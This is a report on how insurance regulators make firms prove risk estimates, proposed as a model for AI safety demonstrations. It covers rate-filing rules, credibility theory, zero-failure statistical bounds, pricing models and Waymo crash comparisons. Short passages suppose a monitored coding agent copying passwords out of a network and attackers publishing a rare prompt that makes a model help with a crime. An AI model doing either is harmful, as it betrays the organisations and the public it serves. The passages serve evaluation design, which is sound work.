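# Insurance Regulators' Actuarial Justification Standards as a Model for AI Safety Demonstrations

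## How insurance regulators make firms prove their estimates of risk

Actuarial justification is the data, methods and signed reasoning that an insurer gives a regulator to support a price or a capital figure. In most US states, car and home insurers must file this justification before they use a new price or soon afterwards. In the stricter states, the insurer has the burden of proving that the price is right.

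AI developers now make similar claims. They offer test results, and arguments built on those results, to show that a system will stay within some limit on its behaviour, and governments have to decide how much to trust this evidence. Insurance is a reasonable place to look for a standard because its regulators have argued with firms for decades about what counts as proof of a risk estimate. The comparison is imperfect, largely because most insurance evidence concerns averages over many losses, while many of the most important AI claims concern events that are rare or have never happened.

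### Pricing before the cost arrives

An insurer has to set its price before it knows what a policy will cost, sometimes years before, so the price is a forecast, whereas a manufacturer knows roughly what a product cost to make before selling it. An insurer that guesses too low may not notice for a while, because its prices attract customers and premiums come in before claims, which makes the accounts look healthy. When the claims arrive, it doesn't have enough to pay them, and the losers include policyholders who had no way to check the forecast. Competition makes this worse because when several insurers bid for the same customer, the lowest estimate tends to win, and it is also the one most likely to be too low.

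Besides its price, a firm must justify its capital, the money it holds beyond what it expects to pay out. Suppose ordinary claims cost an insurer $6 million a year, and a storm costing $200 million strikes about once in 50 years. The storm adds an average of $4 million a year, so $10 million is a sound estimate of the yearly cost, leaving aside expenses and profit. If the insurer charges that amount, it collects $10 million in the storm year and owes $206 million. Even though its price was correct, it goes bankrupt unless it has enough capital or has bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

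Capital rules concern how bad a year an insurer could survive. The European Union requires enough capital to cover a loss expected only once in 200 years, which the insurer calculates with the regulator's standard formula or, with permission, its own internal model. Rules on prices can also address protection against rare losses. The Florida Statutes' *Rate standards* (2025), the state's rating law, bars the regulator from rejecting a price as excessive solely because the insurer bought catastrophe reinsurance up to its estimated 250-year loss.

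### The three-part price standard

Under most US rating laws, a rate (the price per unit of cover) must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In Florida, a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce a profit that is unreasonably high for the risk involved, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the service. A rate is inadequate if it and investment income together are clearly insufficient to cover the projected losses and expenses. In California, a rate is excessive if a hypothetical, reasonably efficient insurer could expect more than a fair return from it, according to the definition that Wang (2025, *State Farm Generals Letter to All Parties*) attached to a filing in a rate dispute.

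The third part, unfair discrimination, has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Insurers discriminate all the time, for example by charging young drivers more than middle-aged ones. Florida's law treats discounts or surcharges as unfairly discriminatory if they bear no reasonable relationship to the differences in expected loss and expense.

An insurer has to aim for the middle to meet this standard, because padding its estimate to avoid an inadequate rate pushes it towards an excessive one. The fourth principle of the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement Of Principles Ratemaking* (2021) ties the legal tests to a number. A rate passes all three tests under this principle if it is an actuarially sound estimate of the expected total cost of taking on the individual risk. The society, a professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance, rescinded the statement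 in December 2020 and reinstated it the following May for use in US-regulated ratemaking. Insurance Journal (2021) attributed the reversal to pressure from actuaries who represented regulators and consumers.

Cavanaugh, Merkord and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Perspectives on Algorithmic Bias and Unfair Discrimination*, surveyed insurance regulators in all 50 states and received ten responses. Most respondents did not accept that actuarial soundness alone settled their concerns about unfair discrimination. The sample is small and self-selected, but their view makes sense because a variable can predict losses well and still act as a stand-in for race.

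### When the proof falls due

States differ considerably in when insurers must file their rates and whether they need approval first. *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, charts the systems. The strictest is prior approval, under which an insurer may not use a rate until the regulator has accepted it. Under "file and use", the insurer can charge the new rate once it has filed, though the regulator may disapprove it later. Under "use and file", the insurer can charge the rate first and must file within a fixed number of days. Flex rating exempts small changes from prior approval, and under "no file" the insurer only keeps its records available in case the regulator asks for them.

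A state often applies several of these filing rules at once. New Hampshire applies file and use to personal insurance in competitive markets, requires prior approval for it in noncompetitive ones, and requires no filing for large commercial policies. Illinois lets car and home insurers file within ten days of using a rate. Wyoming requires no filing for most property and casualty insurance unless the commissioner has found a lack of competition. The pattern suggests legislators require less proof where they expect competitors or well-advised buyers to restrain prices.

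Despite its name, Florida's "file and use" procedure is close to prior approval in practice, because the insurer must file at least 90 days before the new rate takes effect and hold the rate back during the review. An insurer that prefers speed can choose "use and file" instead and submit within 30 days after the rate takes effect. But if the regulator then finds the rate excessive, the insurer must refund or credit the part of the premium that it could not justify.

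California requires prior approval of rates for most personal and commercial lines under Proposition 103, a 1988 ballot measure. Even there, a rate application can be approved without the commissioner acting on it. Under the Insurance Code, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, an application counts as approved 60 days after public notice unless there is a hearing or the commissioner refuses one in writing. In any event, it counts as approved after 180 days unless the commissioner has disapproved it following a hearing or extraordinary circumstances apply. If the rate change exceeds 7 percent for personal insurance or 15 percent for commercial, the commissioner must hold a hearing when someone makes a timely request.

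The California Department of Insurance's *Prior Approval Rate Application Filing Instructions* (2026) address ways of getting around both provisions. The department frequently asks applicants to waive the deadlines, and an insurer that refuses may face a notice of hearing. An insurer could try to stay under the 7 percent threshold by filing two increases of 6.9 percent in quick succession. If the second application arrives before the first increase takes effect, the department notifies the public of the combined increase of 14.3 percent.

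### Who has to prove what

The California Code of Regulations' *Burden of Proof*, a single sentence, requires the insurer to prove "every fact necessary" to establish that its rate meets the three-part standard and breaks no other provision of the state's rating law. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not, which is the usual test in civil cases and far lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The requirement to prove every fact probably matters more than the standard of proof. If a filing rests on a trend in claim costs, an expense figure and a forecast of investment income, a gap in any one of them counts against the insurer.

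Florida uses the same standard. Its Office of Insurance Regulation can review a rate at any time. If the office notifies an insurer of a preliminary finding against a rate, the insurer has 60 days to file information it believes proves the rate is reasonable, adequate and fair. The insurer also has the burden of proof in any administrative proceeding about the rate's legality. But for a year after an approved rate takes effect, the office may not disapprove it as excessive unless it finds a material misrepresentation or error.

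Florida also reverses the burden of proof for homes that would cost $1 million or more to replace, so the office has to establish that the rate is excessive. The insurer must still hand over the loss and expense data that the office reasonably needs. A regulator that had to prove its case from public information alone would seldom succeed.

Deadlines weaken these requirements. An insurer that reaches a hearing has to prove its case, but if the regulator runs out of time, the rate can take effect without anyone having tested the proof. The effectiveness of a burden-of-proof rule with an automatic approval date therefore depends on whether the regulator has enough staff to review filings in time.

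### What the signatories vouch for

The people who sign these filings face penalties for lying in them. In Florida, a property insurer's chief executive or chief financial officer, together with its chief actuary, must certify under oath that they have reviewed the filing, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth or misleading omission, and that the information fairly presents the basis of the rate. They must also certify that the rate reflects the savings they can reasonably expect from new legislation. California requires an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, that the filing is true, complete and correct. The affidavit must also state that the insurer does not use price optimization, the practice of charging some customers more because they are willing to pay more.

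The actuary must also follow professional standards, which the Actuarial Standards Board writes for US actuaries. Its *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 53* (2017) covers cost estimates. An actuary who follows it first decides on the "intended measure", the quantity to be estimated, which may be the mean, the mean plus a margin for risk, or a chosen percentile of the reasonably possible outcomes. The actuary then selects methods and assumptions that, in the actuary's professional judgement, have "no known significant bias" in the aggregate relative to that measure, and discloses the measure, the methods and the material assumptions.

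The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010) covers how much actuaries should disclose. The board has been revising it, and the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026) announced the latest draft in March. According to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which handles complaints about actuaries' conduct, the disclosure should allow another qualified actuary to evaluate whether the work is reasonable. Actuaries who relied on someone else for something material cannot avoid responsibility just by disclosing that they did so.

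An actuary who signs an estimate promises that it was made honestly and by a proper method, not that losses will match it. Even the method is partly a matter of discretion, since an actuary may depart from the board's guidance and disclose the departure. The board limited Standard No. 53 to cost estimates, where actuaries found it easier to agree, because they differed so widely over pricing, price optimization and rate filings.

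### Five parts of a burden-of-proof rule

The California and Florida rules are similar in outline. Splitting each into five parts makes it easier to compare them with each other and with any rules a government might write for AI.

| Part | California | Florida |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must prove | The insurer | The insurer, except that the regulator must prove a rate excessive for homes of $1 million or more |
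| What claim | The rate is not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory | The same |
| To what standard | Preponderance of the evidence, for every necessary fact | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Who checks | The commissioner's department; consumers can request a hearing | The Office of Insurance Regulation; an administrative law judge if the insurer requests a hearing |
| What happens if proof fails or expires | The commissioner disapproves the rate, and an unlawful rate may not remain in effect | The office orders a new rate, with refunds under "use and file"; insurers must renew their proof each year |

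Florida insurers must justify their rates again every year. Under the state's annual-filing law, in FindLaw's text, an insurer submits either a full filing by an actuary or, if it proposes no change, an actuary's certification that the existing rates are actuarially sound and not inadequate. The state commission's acceptance of a hurricane model can also lapse, and an insurer may then use the model for only 120 more days, under the Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*.

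### What an AI developer would have to prove

An AI safety demonstration is evidence that an AI system stays within a stated bound on its behaviour. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where an operator has to argue that a particular plant is safe. A safety case is roughly like a whole rate filing, and a demonstration is like one of the exhibits in it.

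Either one needs a claim that evidence could refute. An example could be that a particular coding agent, working inside a company's network with a specified monitor running, will copy passwords out of the network in no more than one task in 100,000. This claim specifies the system, the setting, the safeguard, the forbidden act and the rate, whereas "This model is safe" is too vague to test. A regulator could put the specific claim in the second row of the table and then debate the other four rows.

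Rare failures are harder to estimate from test results than common insurance claims are from claims records. An insurer with 100,000 car policies, each with a 5 percent chance of a claim in a year, should expect 5,000 claims. If the policies are independent, the actual count will land within about 140 of that figure 19 years out of 20, so an estimate that is 10 percent off shows up almost at once. If the coding agent is run on 100,000 independent test tasks and its true failure rate is exactly at the bound, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures. If the true rate is twice the bound, that chance is still 14 percent. These figures also assume that the tests match the agent's operating conditions, meaning the mix of tasks, users and attackers that it meets in real use.

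The incentives also differ. The price standard penalises errors in both directions, whereas a safety bound is wrong only if it understates the risk, and a developer who wants to release a product has a reason to understate it.

Insurers sometimes have to set prices without a claims record. For a new kind of cover, an actuary following Standard No. 53 considers data from similar covers and data on the underlying events, then adjusts for the differences. For entirely new programmes, California accepts applications based on projected premiums and losses. Later claims can expose a bad projection, and the harm until then is mostly some mispriced policies. An AI developer can also use data from similar systems, but waiting for experience to correct the estimate is much worse if the first failure could be a catastrophe.

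## Loss records: how much experience counts as proof

An insurer seldom has enough claims to know its loss rate exactly, so it has to decide how far to trust the claims it does have. Actuaries express that trust as credibility, a weight from 0 to 1 that a body of loss data earns against other information. If the weight is Z, then:

Estimate = Z × (observed rate) + (1 − Z) × (rate from other information)

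*Credibility* (Mahler and Dean, 2001), a textbook chapter for student actuaries, uses carpenters' workers' compensation insurance as an example. The current rate is $10 per $100 of payroll, and a rate based on recent claims alone would be $5. If the recent claims get a weight, Z, of one half, the new rate is $7.50, but the difficult part is choosing Z.

### How many claims are enough

The classical method begins with the number of claims at which a record can stand alone, with Z equal to 1. Suppose claims arrive independently and at a steady rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is n, the standard deviation is √n, and the typical error is 1/√n as a share of the total. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90 percent of the time. An actuary who wants to be within 5 percent of the true frequency, with 90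 percent confidence, therefore needs:

1.645/√n = 0.05, so n = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

For home insurance with 0.04 claims per house per year, that means watching about 27,000 houses for a year.

There is no mathematical reason to prefer 90 percent confidence and a 5 percent margin. In Mahler and Dean's table, 164 claims are enough for 80 percent confidence of being within 10 percent, while 99 percent confidence of being within 2.5 percent takes 10,616. They admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and that, for recurring problems, someone may have made it decades ago.

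The 1,082-claim standard also covers only how often claims occur. The average cost per policy also depends on their size, and a few huge claims can distort it. According to *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter in an open actuarial textbook, the actuary should multiply the standard by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. If CV is 3, the insurer needs about 10,800 claims.

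Records with fewer than 1,082 claims get partial weight under the square-root rule, Z = √(n/1,082), where n is the number of claims. A record of 271 claims, for example, gets a weight of about one half. The rule uses a square root because multiplying an average by Z multiplies its variance by Z², or n/1,082. This exactly cancels the extra variance of the smaller sample, so the record adds no more variance to the price than 1,082 claims would. The rule is designed to keep prices stable rather than to make them as accurate as possible.

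The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published a formula in 1967 that was designed for accuracy instead: Z = n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is the average variance in one policyholder's results divided by the variance between policyholders' true averages. If policyholders differ a lot from each other, k is small and their own records count for more.

A driver had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, in a population that averages 0.2. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the average variance within a driver's record is also 0.2. If the variance between drivers' true rates is 0.02, then k, the ratio of the first variance to the second, is 10 years, and Z, the weight given to the driver's own record, is 5/15. The estimate for this driver is therefore 0.33 accidents a year.

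Mahler (1986) found in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* that the classical standard is in practice roughly eight times Bühlmann's k, both measured in claims. A standard of 1,082 therefore corresponds to a k of about 135, and 271 claims would get a weight of two thirds under Bühlmann's method instead of one half under the classical one. Bühlmann's Z never reaches 1, however long the record is.

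### What fills the remaining weight

When a loss record has a weight of one half, the other half of the price comes from other information, such as the current rate, last year's estimate adjusted for inflation, or the average for a larger group. Choosing that information badly can do as much damage as bad data.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013) sets the professional rules. An actuary should use other experience only if it resembles the insurer's own, or can be adjusted to resemble it, in demographics, coverage, claim frequency, claim size and any other characteristics that matter. The actuary should also consider whether recent data predict better than old data, and whether part of a data set differs from the rest.

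The standard is strict about how similar the experience must be, but it sets no minimum number of claims. It lets an actuary assign full, partial or zero credibility without a rigorous mathematical model. Actuaries disclose the procedure "whenever appropriate" in their own professional judgement. Where no similar experience exists, they use judgement and whatever data they have. Hurricane insurers are often in this position because even a long record contains few severe storms, so they use simulation.

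### Records with no failures

The square-root rule does not work for a system that has never failed, because it counts claims and so gives the system's record zero weight, whether the record covers ten trials or ten million. Bühlmann's formula can count trials instead, but using it that way requires estimating k from a population of comparable systems with known failure rates.

Statisticians have a simpler tool. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Any p that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely is too high to be plausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound:

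p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials with no failures. For the coding agent from the previous section, with a bound of one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half, to about 4.7 million trials for the one-in-a-million claim.

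A bound of this kind can mislead if the developer chooses which tests to report. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing. A developer who builds and tests 14 such systems has a better than even chance that at least one will pass and can be submitted, so a regulator would need to know about all 14 tests.

### Why testing alone runs out

Aviation regulators faced this problem long before it arose in AI. They wanted catastrophic failures of flight-control systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, proving that takes three billion hours without a failure, which would take one computer running continuously 342,000 years, or 10,000 computers 34 years.

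Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined ways to demonstrate very low failure rates without impractically long testing. One was to extrapolate from the falling rate of bugs during debugging, but they found that this also takes too much testing when the rates are so low. Another was to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, the combined rate is tiny as long as the failures are independent, but proving independence at that level takes as much testing as proving the reliability directly. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

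Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts with almost no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t hours without a failure, the assessor should give it only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. Anyone who claims much more must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that design methods, past products or formal proofs could justify one-in-a-billion claims.

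An assessor can still be confident in a very reliable system, but most of that confidence has to come from somewhere other than the test record, so the assessor should have to state it openly. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, helped to develop one way of doing so, known as conservative Bayesian methods. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the method assumes the worst about everything left unstated. For example, an assessor may be 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1 percent is the chance that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as about one in 100.

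Clean tests reduce that doubt, since a system that always fails would have failed already. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a system has no relevant flaw, and that if it does have one, the worst case is a failure rate just above one in a million. To become 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, the assessor needs about 5.1 million clean trials if θ is 0.1, 2.9 million if it is 0.5, and 750,000 if it is 0.9. Strong prior evidence greatly reduces the testing needed, but the method can't supply that evidence. A θ of 0.9 might be defensible for a small program that engineers have checked line by line. It is hard to see what would justify it for a large neural network, whose developers can't inspect its behaviour in the same way.

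### Updates, attackers and copies

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, that the trial conditions resemble its operating conditions, and that the outcomes of the trials are independent. AI systems can violate all three assumptions.

Car insurers can treat a population of drivers as roughly stable from one year to the next, but a developer can replace an AI system overnight. A product that handles 10,000 tasks a day takes 300 days to reach three million, and its developer may well update it before then. The old record still has some value as evidence after an update, but counting it in full would assume that the update changed nothing. Credibility theory would instead treat the old version's record as other information, with a weight that depends on how much versions tend to differ.

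Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to crashes involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The model treats each software release as a separate change in risk. When fitted, it showed more variation between releases than between cities. That result is weak, though, because the public data contain only three version labels, and one of them covers about 99 percent of the crashes.

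Attackers are a worse problem because they choose their inputs. If one prompt in a billion makes a model help with a crime, three million randomly chosen prompts would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time and publish it for others. The failure rate then depends on how many people want the model to fail, which no sample of ordinary use can measure. Laboratory tests of language models have the same weakness unless testers search as hard as real attackers do.

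Copies of one model also share its flaws, so every copy may make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas one driver misjudging a junction doesn't make other drivers more likely to misjudge theirs. This reduces the evidence that repeated runs provide. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the three million runs count as only about 6,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in a million to roughly one in 2,000.

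Shared flaws also increase the capital an insurer needs, because they can cause many failures at once. A fleet with one crash a day has the same yearly average as a fleet with 365 crashes on one afternoon each year. An insurer could charge both the same amount for expected losses, but it would need far more capital for the second fleet.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars probably come closer than any other AI system to having a proper loss record. US companies must report their crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and human drivers provide a comparison.

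Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. This is the 3/n rule applied to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would have taken 8.8 billion miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

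Insurance claims are more common than deaths, so comparing them produced useful results much sooner. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's third-party liability claims, which arise when a driver has injured someone else or damaged their property, with those for private cars. They counted claims that ended, or would probably end, in a liability payment as a rough measure of fault. Their benchmark covered more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles by private cars, matched to Waymo's service areas by zip code.

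In its first 3.8 million driverless miles, in San Francisco and the Phoenix area, Waymo had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers. It had no injury claims, against about 1.1 per million miles for humans. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's true injury claim rate could have been as high as 0.79, so the reduction could have been only about 29 percent rather than the observed 100 percent. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, object that the human rates rested on estimates of how far insured people drove each year, which may be inaccurate.

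A follow-up covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, rates 88 and 92 percent lower than those of human drivers. Compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety features, Waymo's rates were 86 and 90 percent lower.

Two injury claims would get a weight of only about 4 percent under the square-root rule, so an insurer could hardly use them to set a price. But human drivers would have had about 25 over the same distance, and chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Showing that a system beats a benchmark by a wide margin takes much less data than measuring its failure rate precisely. An AI safety rule could make use of this by setting a fixed comparison, but only where a benchmark exists.

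The newest independent comparison supports the general finding but shows a smaller reduction. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a July study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. Companies have had to report trivial scrapes that a person would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68 percent reduction.

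The reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and the other companies don't disclose their mileage. A regulator can't calculate a failure rate from a count of failures unless the developer also discloses the number of trials.

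Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury than the human benchmark. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95 percent lower, at about three compared with the 58 implied by the benchmark. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones but did not adjust the rate for serious crashes. The figures combine all software releases because splitting them would leave too few miles in each group. They cover only surface streets and include little or no driving in snow.

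### Deaths and new cities

None of this shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause just under three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would fall slightly short of the 275 million miles needed for proof. Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the mileage for a statistical test of deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries. It also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its system avoided every crash when it replaced the car that started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other car. In credibility terms, the simulations are other information, and their value depends on how realistic they are.

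When Waymo enters a new city, the question is how similar that city is to the ones where it has already driven. Jang analysed 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, including minor ones and regardless of fault. The table compares Jang's weights, based on a version of Bühlmann's formula that counts miles, with weights from the square-root rule, which counts crashes.

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Square-root weight | Jang's weight | Jang's blended rate |
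| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 6.98 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.90 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.15 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Phoenix has the most miles and the lowest crash rate, so its own record gets more weight under a rule that counts miles than under one that counts crashes. Jang's weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of the estimate.

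For each city with no record, Jang used road layouts, population and human crash data to measure how similar it was to the four cities with records, and gave the more similar ones more weight. The Actuarial Standards Board's rule on similar experience seems to call for this kind of adjustment, but Jang could not show that it helped. The model predicted each of the four cities from the other three no better with the similarity measure than without it. Simulations suggested that detecting a benefit would take about twelve cities.

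The forecasts are very uncertain. For Miami, Jang's central estimate is 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold range. The central estimates for Boston and Denver are 1.18 and 0.98. All three are far below the lowest rate in the table, which should make a reviewer suspicious. They are probably low because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software release. In the fitted model, the release involved in almost all the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Including that effect would raise the three estimates to roughly four to seven crashes per million miles, close to the rates in Waymo's existing cities.

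## Pricing models: what a filing must contain, and how good statistics have justified bad prices

Credibility theory helps an insurer decide how much to trust one group's claims record. But a car insurer prices by age, address, vehicle, driving history and many other characteristics at once, and most combinations of these include too few drivers to provide a useful claims record. Insurers therefore use pricing models, which estimate the effect of each characteristic from all the policies together and combine the effects into a price.

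### How a generalised linear model sets a price

Most predictive models in US personal car and home insurance are generalised linear models (GLMs), according to the NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper that guides state regulators in checking such models.

To build one, the modeller chooses a quantity to predict, such as the cost of claims per policy, and assumes a probability distribution for it. The model adds up weighted characteristics of the policyholder, and a "link function" turns the sum into a prediction. Pricing models often use a logarithmic link, which makes each characteristic multiply the price instead of adding to it.

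Suppose an insurer has 10,000 drivers and two rating factors, age and location. The table gives the average yearly claims cost and the number of drivers in each group.

| | Country | City |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 or over | $400 (6,000 drivers) | $600 (2,000 drivers) |
| Under 25 | $800 (500 drivers) | $1,200 (1,500 drivers) |

A GLM fitted to these figures gives:

log(expected cost) = 5.99 + 0.69 × (under 25) + 0.41 × (city)

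Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. Undoing the logarithm turns the weights into a base price of $400 and multipliers of 2 for young drivers and 1.5 for city drivers. A young city driver pays $400 × 2 × 1.5 = $1,200.

Before GLMs, insurers usually looked at one factor at a time. In this example, young drivers cost 2.44 times as much as older ones on average, and city drivers cost 1.99 times as much as country ones. Both figures are too high because most young drivers live in the city, so each one includes part of the other factor's effect. The GLM avoids this double counting. If the insurer instead used both multipliers and scaled its prices to match total claims, young city drivers would pay about $1,525 and older country drivers about $314.

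Real claims never fit so neatly, so the software picks the weights that make the observed claims most likely. It does this the same way for 20 drivers as for 20,000. The NAIC warns that GLMs effectively treat all their data as fully credible, and that the uncertainty for a group with little data appears only in the margins of error. Some newer versions add a penalty that shrinks the weights, much as the credibility weight Z tempers an estimate. The NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* covers how to review these versions.

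### What changes with tree-based models

A GLM with two weights can't capture an extra effect of being both young and in the city. If those drivers really cost $1,500, the modeller has to notice and add a third weight for the combination. A decision tree can capture the effect without that step, because it splits the policies by age, then splits the young drivers by location, and predicts the average cost in each final group.

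One tree is a crude predictor, so insurers combine hundreds. A random forest averages trees fitted to different random samples of the data. A gradient boosting machine builds its trees in sequence, each one correcting some of the remaining error. In the example, the first prediction for everyone might be the overall average, $580. If the next tree isolates the young city drivers, who cost $1,200, their prediction is $620 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model raises it by a tenth of that, to $642, and later trees reduce the remaining error.

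The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) describes learning rates of 0.2 or less as common and trees with eight or more levels of splits as extremely deep. Even a model of 500 five-level trees could have 16,000 final groups. A regulator can read a GLM's multipliers from a table and ask why youth doubles the price, but a boosted model has no such table. Tree-based models are, in the NAIC's words, "notorious for overfitting", which means fitting chance patterns in the data that won't recur.

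### What regulators ask to see

The NAIC's guidance doesn't change state law, and each state decides how to use it. It ranks each request for information from Level 1, for information a reviewer needs before starting, to Level 4, for information needed only when there are serious concerns. The ranking differs between the two types of model.

| What the insurer supplies | Level for GLMs | Level for tree-based models |
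| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of the data | 1 | 1 |
| How it selected variables | 1 | 1 |
| Variables it considered and rejected | 4 | 4 |
| How it divided data for fitting and testing | 1 | 1 |
| Significance tests for each variable | 1 | Replaced by plots of each variable's importance |
| Rational explanation for each variable's effect | 3 | 1 |
| Sample records with the model's output | 4 | 2 |

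The reviewer asks how the insurer checked that outside data were accurate, complete, representative and free of obvious correlation with protected groups. If the insurer built the model on national data, it has to explain why those data suit the state in question. The reviewer also looks at how the insurer treated missing values, extreme losses and catastrophes.

The significance tests usually involve a p-value, the chance of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the variable had no real connection with losses. The NAIC advises reviewers to question values above 5 percent. It also warns that a p-value means little without knowing how many variables the insurer tried. If an insurer tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001, the evidence is far weaker than if it had tested only that one. With 1,000 independent and useless variables,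 there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will have a p-value that low. It is therefore odd that the list of rejected variables is only a Level 4 request, since a reviewer who never sees it can't tell whether a low p-value reflects a real connection or chance.

Insurers can also check a model on holdout data, which they keep back while fitting it. They can sort the holdout policies by predicted cost, divide them into groups and compare each group's prediction with its actual claims in a "lift chart". For tree-based models, the NAIC asks for lift charts on both the fitting data and the holdout data, because a model that does much better on the fitting data has probably overfitted. Reviewers also ask whether anyone looked at the holdout data before the model was finished.

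When an insurer creates a holdout set by splitting a single data set at random, the test can miss flaws in the data as a whole, because both parts come from the same years, places and claims practices. One severe winter can distort both parts, and a model based on old losses can pass the test even if it is out of date. The NAIC suggests that a reviewer could ask for validation on recent data from the state where the insurer will use the model.

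Many state insurance departments have no actuary of their own, so NAIC staff review models for states that ask. A draft manual by the NAIC (2025) would limit this work mainly to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states. The reports are confidential. The staff don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and they don't analyse whether it correlates with unlawful characteristics or affects some groups more than others. A model can therefore go through this review without anyone testing its effect by race, unless the state does so separately.

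### Whether a correlation is enough

An insurer only needs to forecast costs, so it can reasonably argue that a reliable correlation is enough. A farmer can use a falling barometer to predict rain without thinking that the barometer causes it. When the NAIC wrote its white paper, the actuarial profession's standard on risk classification did not require actuaries to establish cause and effect.

It matters why a variable predicts claims, because the correlation may not last. If it depends on a local or temporary circumstance, it may vanish when that circumstance changes, and a random holdout test won't reveal this risk. Causes also matter for fairness, because a customer who pays more for a trait that doesn't cause claims has no way to earn a lower price.

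Under the NAIC's compromise, an insurer should give a "rational explanation" that goes beyond correlation, but "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". For example, an insurer that used murder or theft figures to predict wind damage would be expected to explain the connection. The requirement is stricter for tree-based models, where the insurer should plot every variable's effect and comment on the ones that cause concern.

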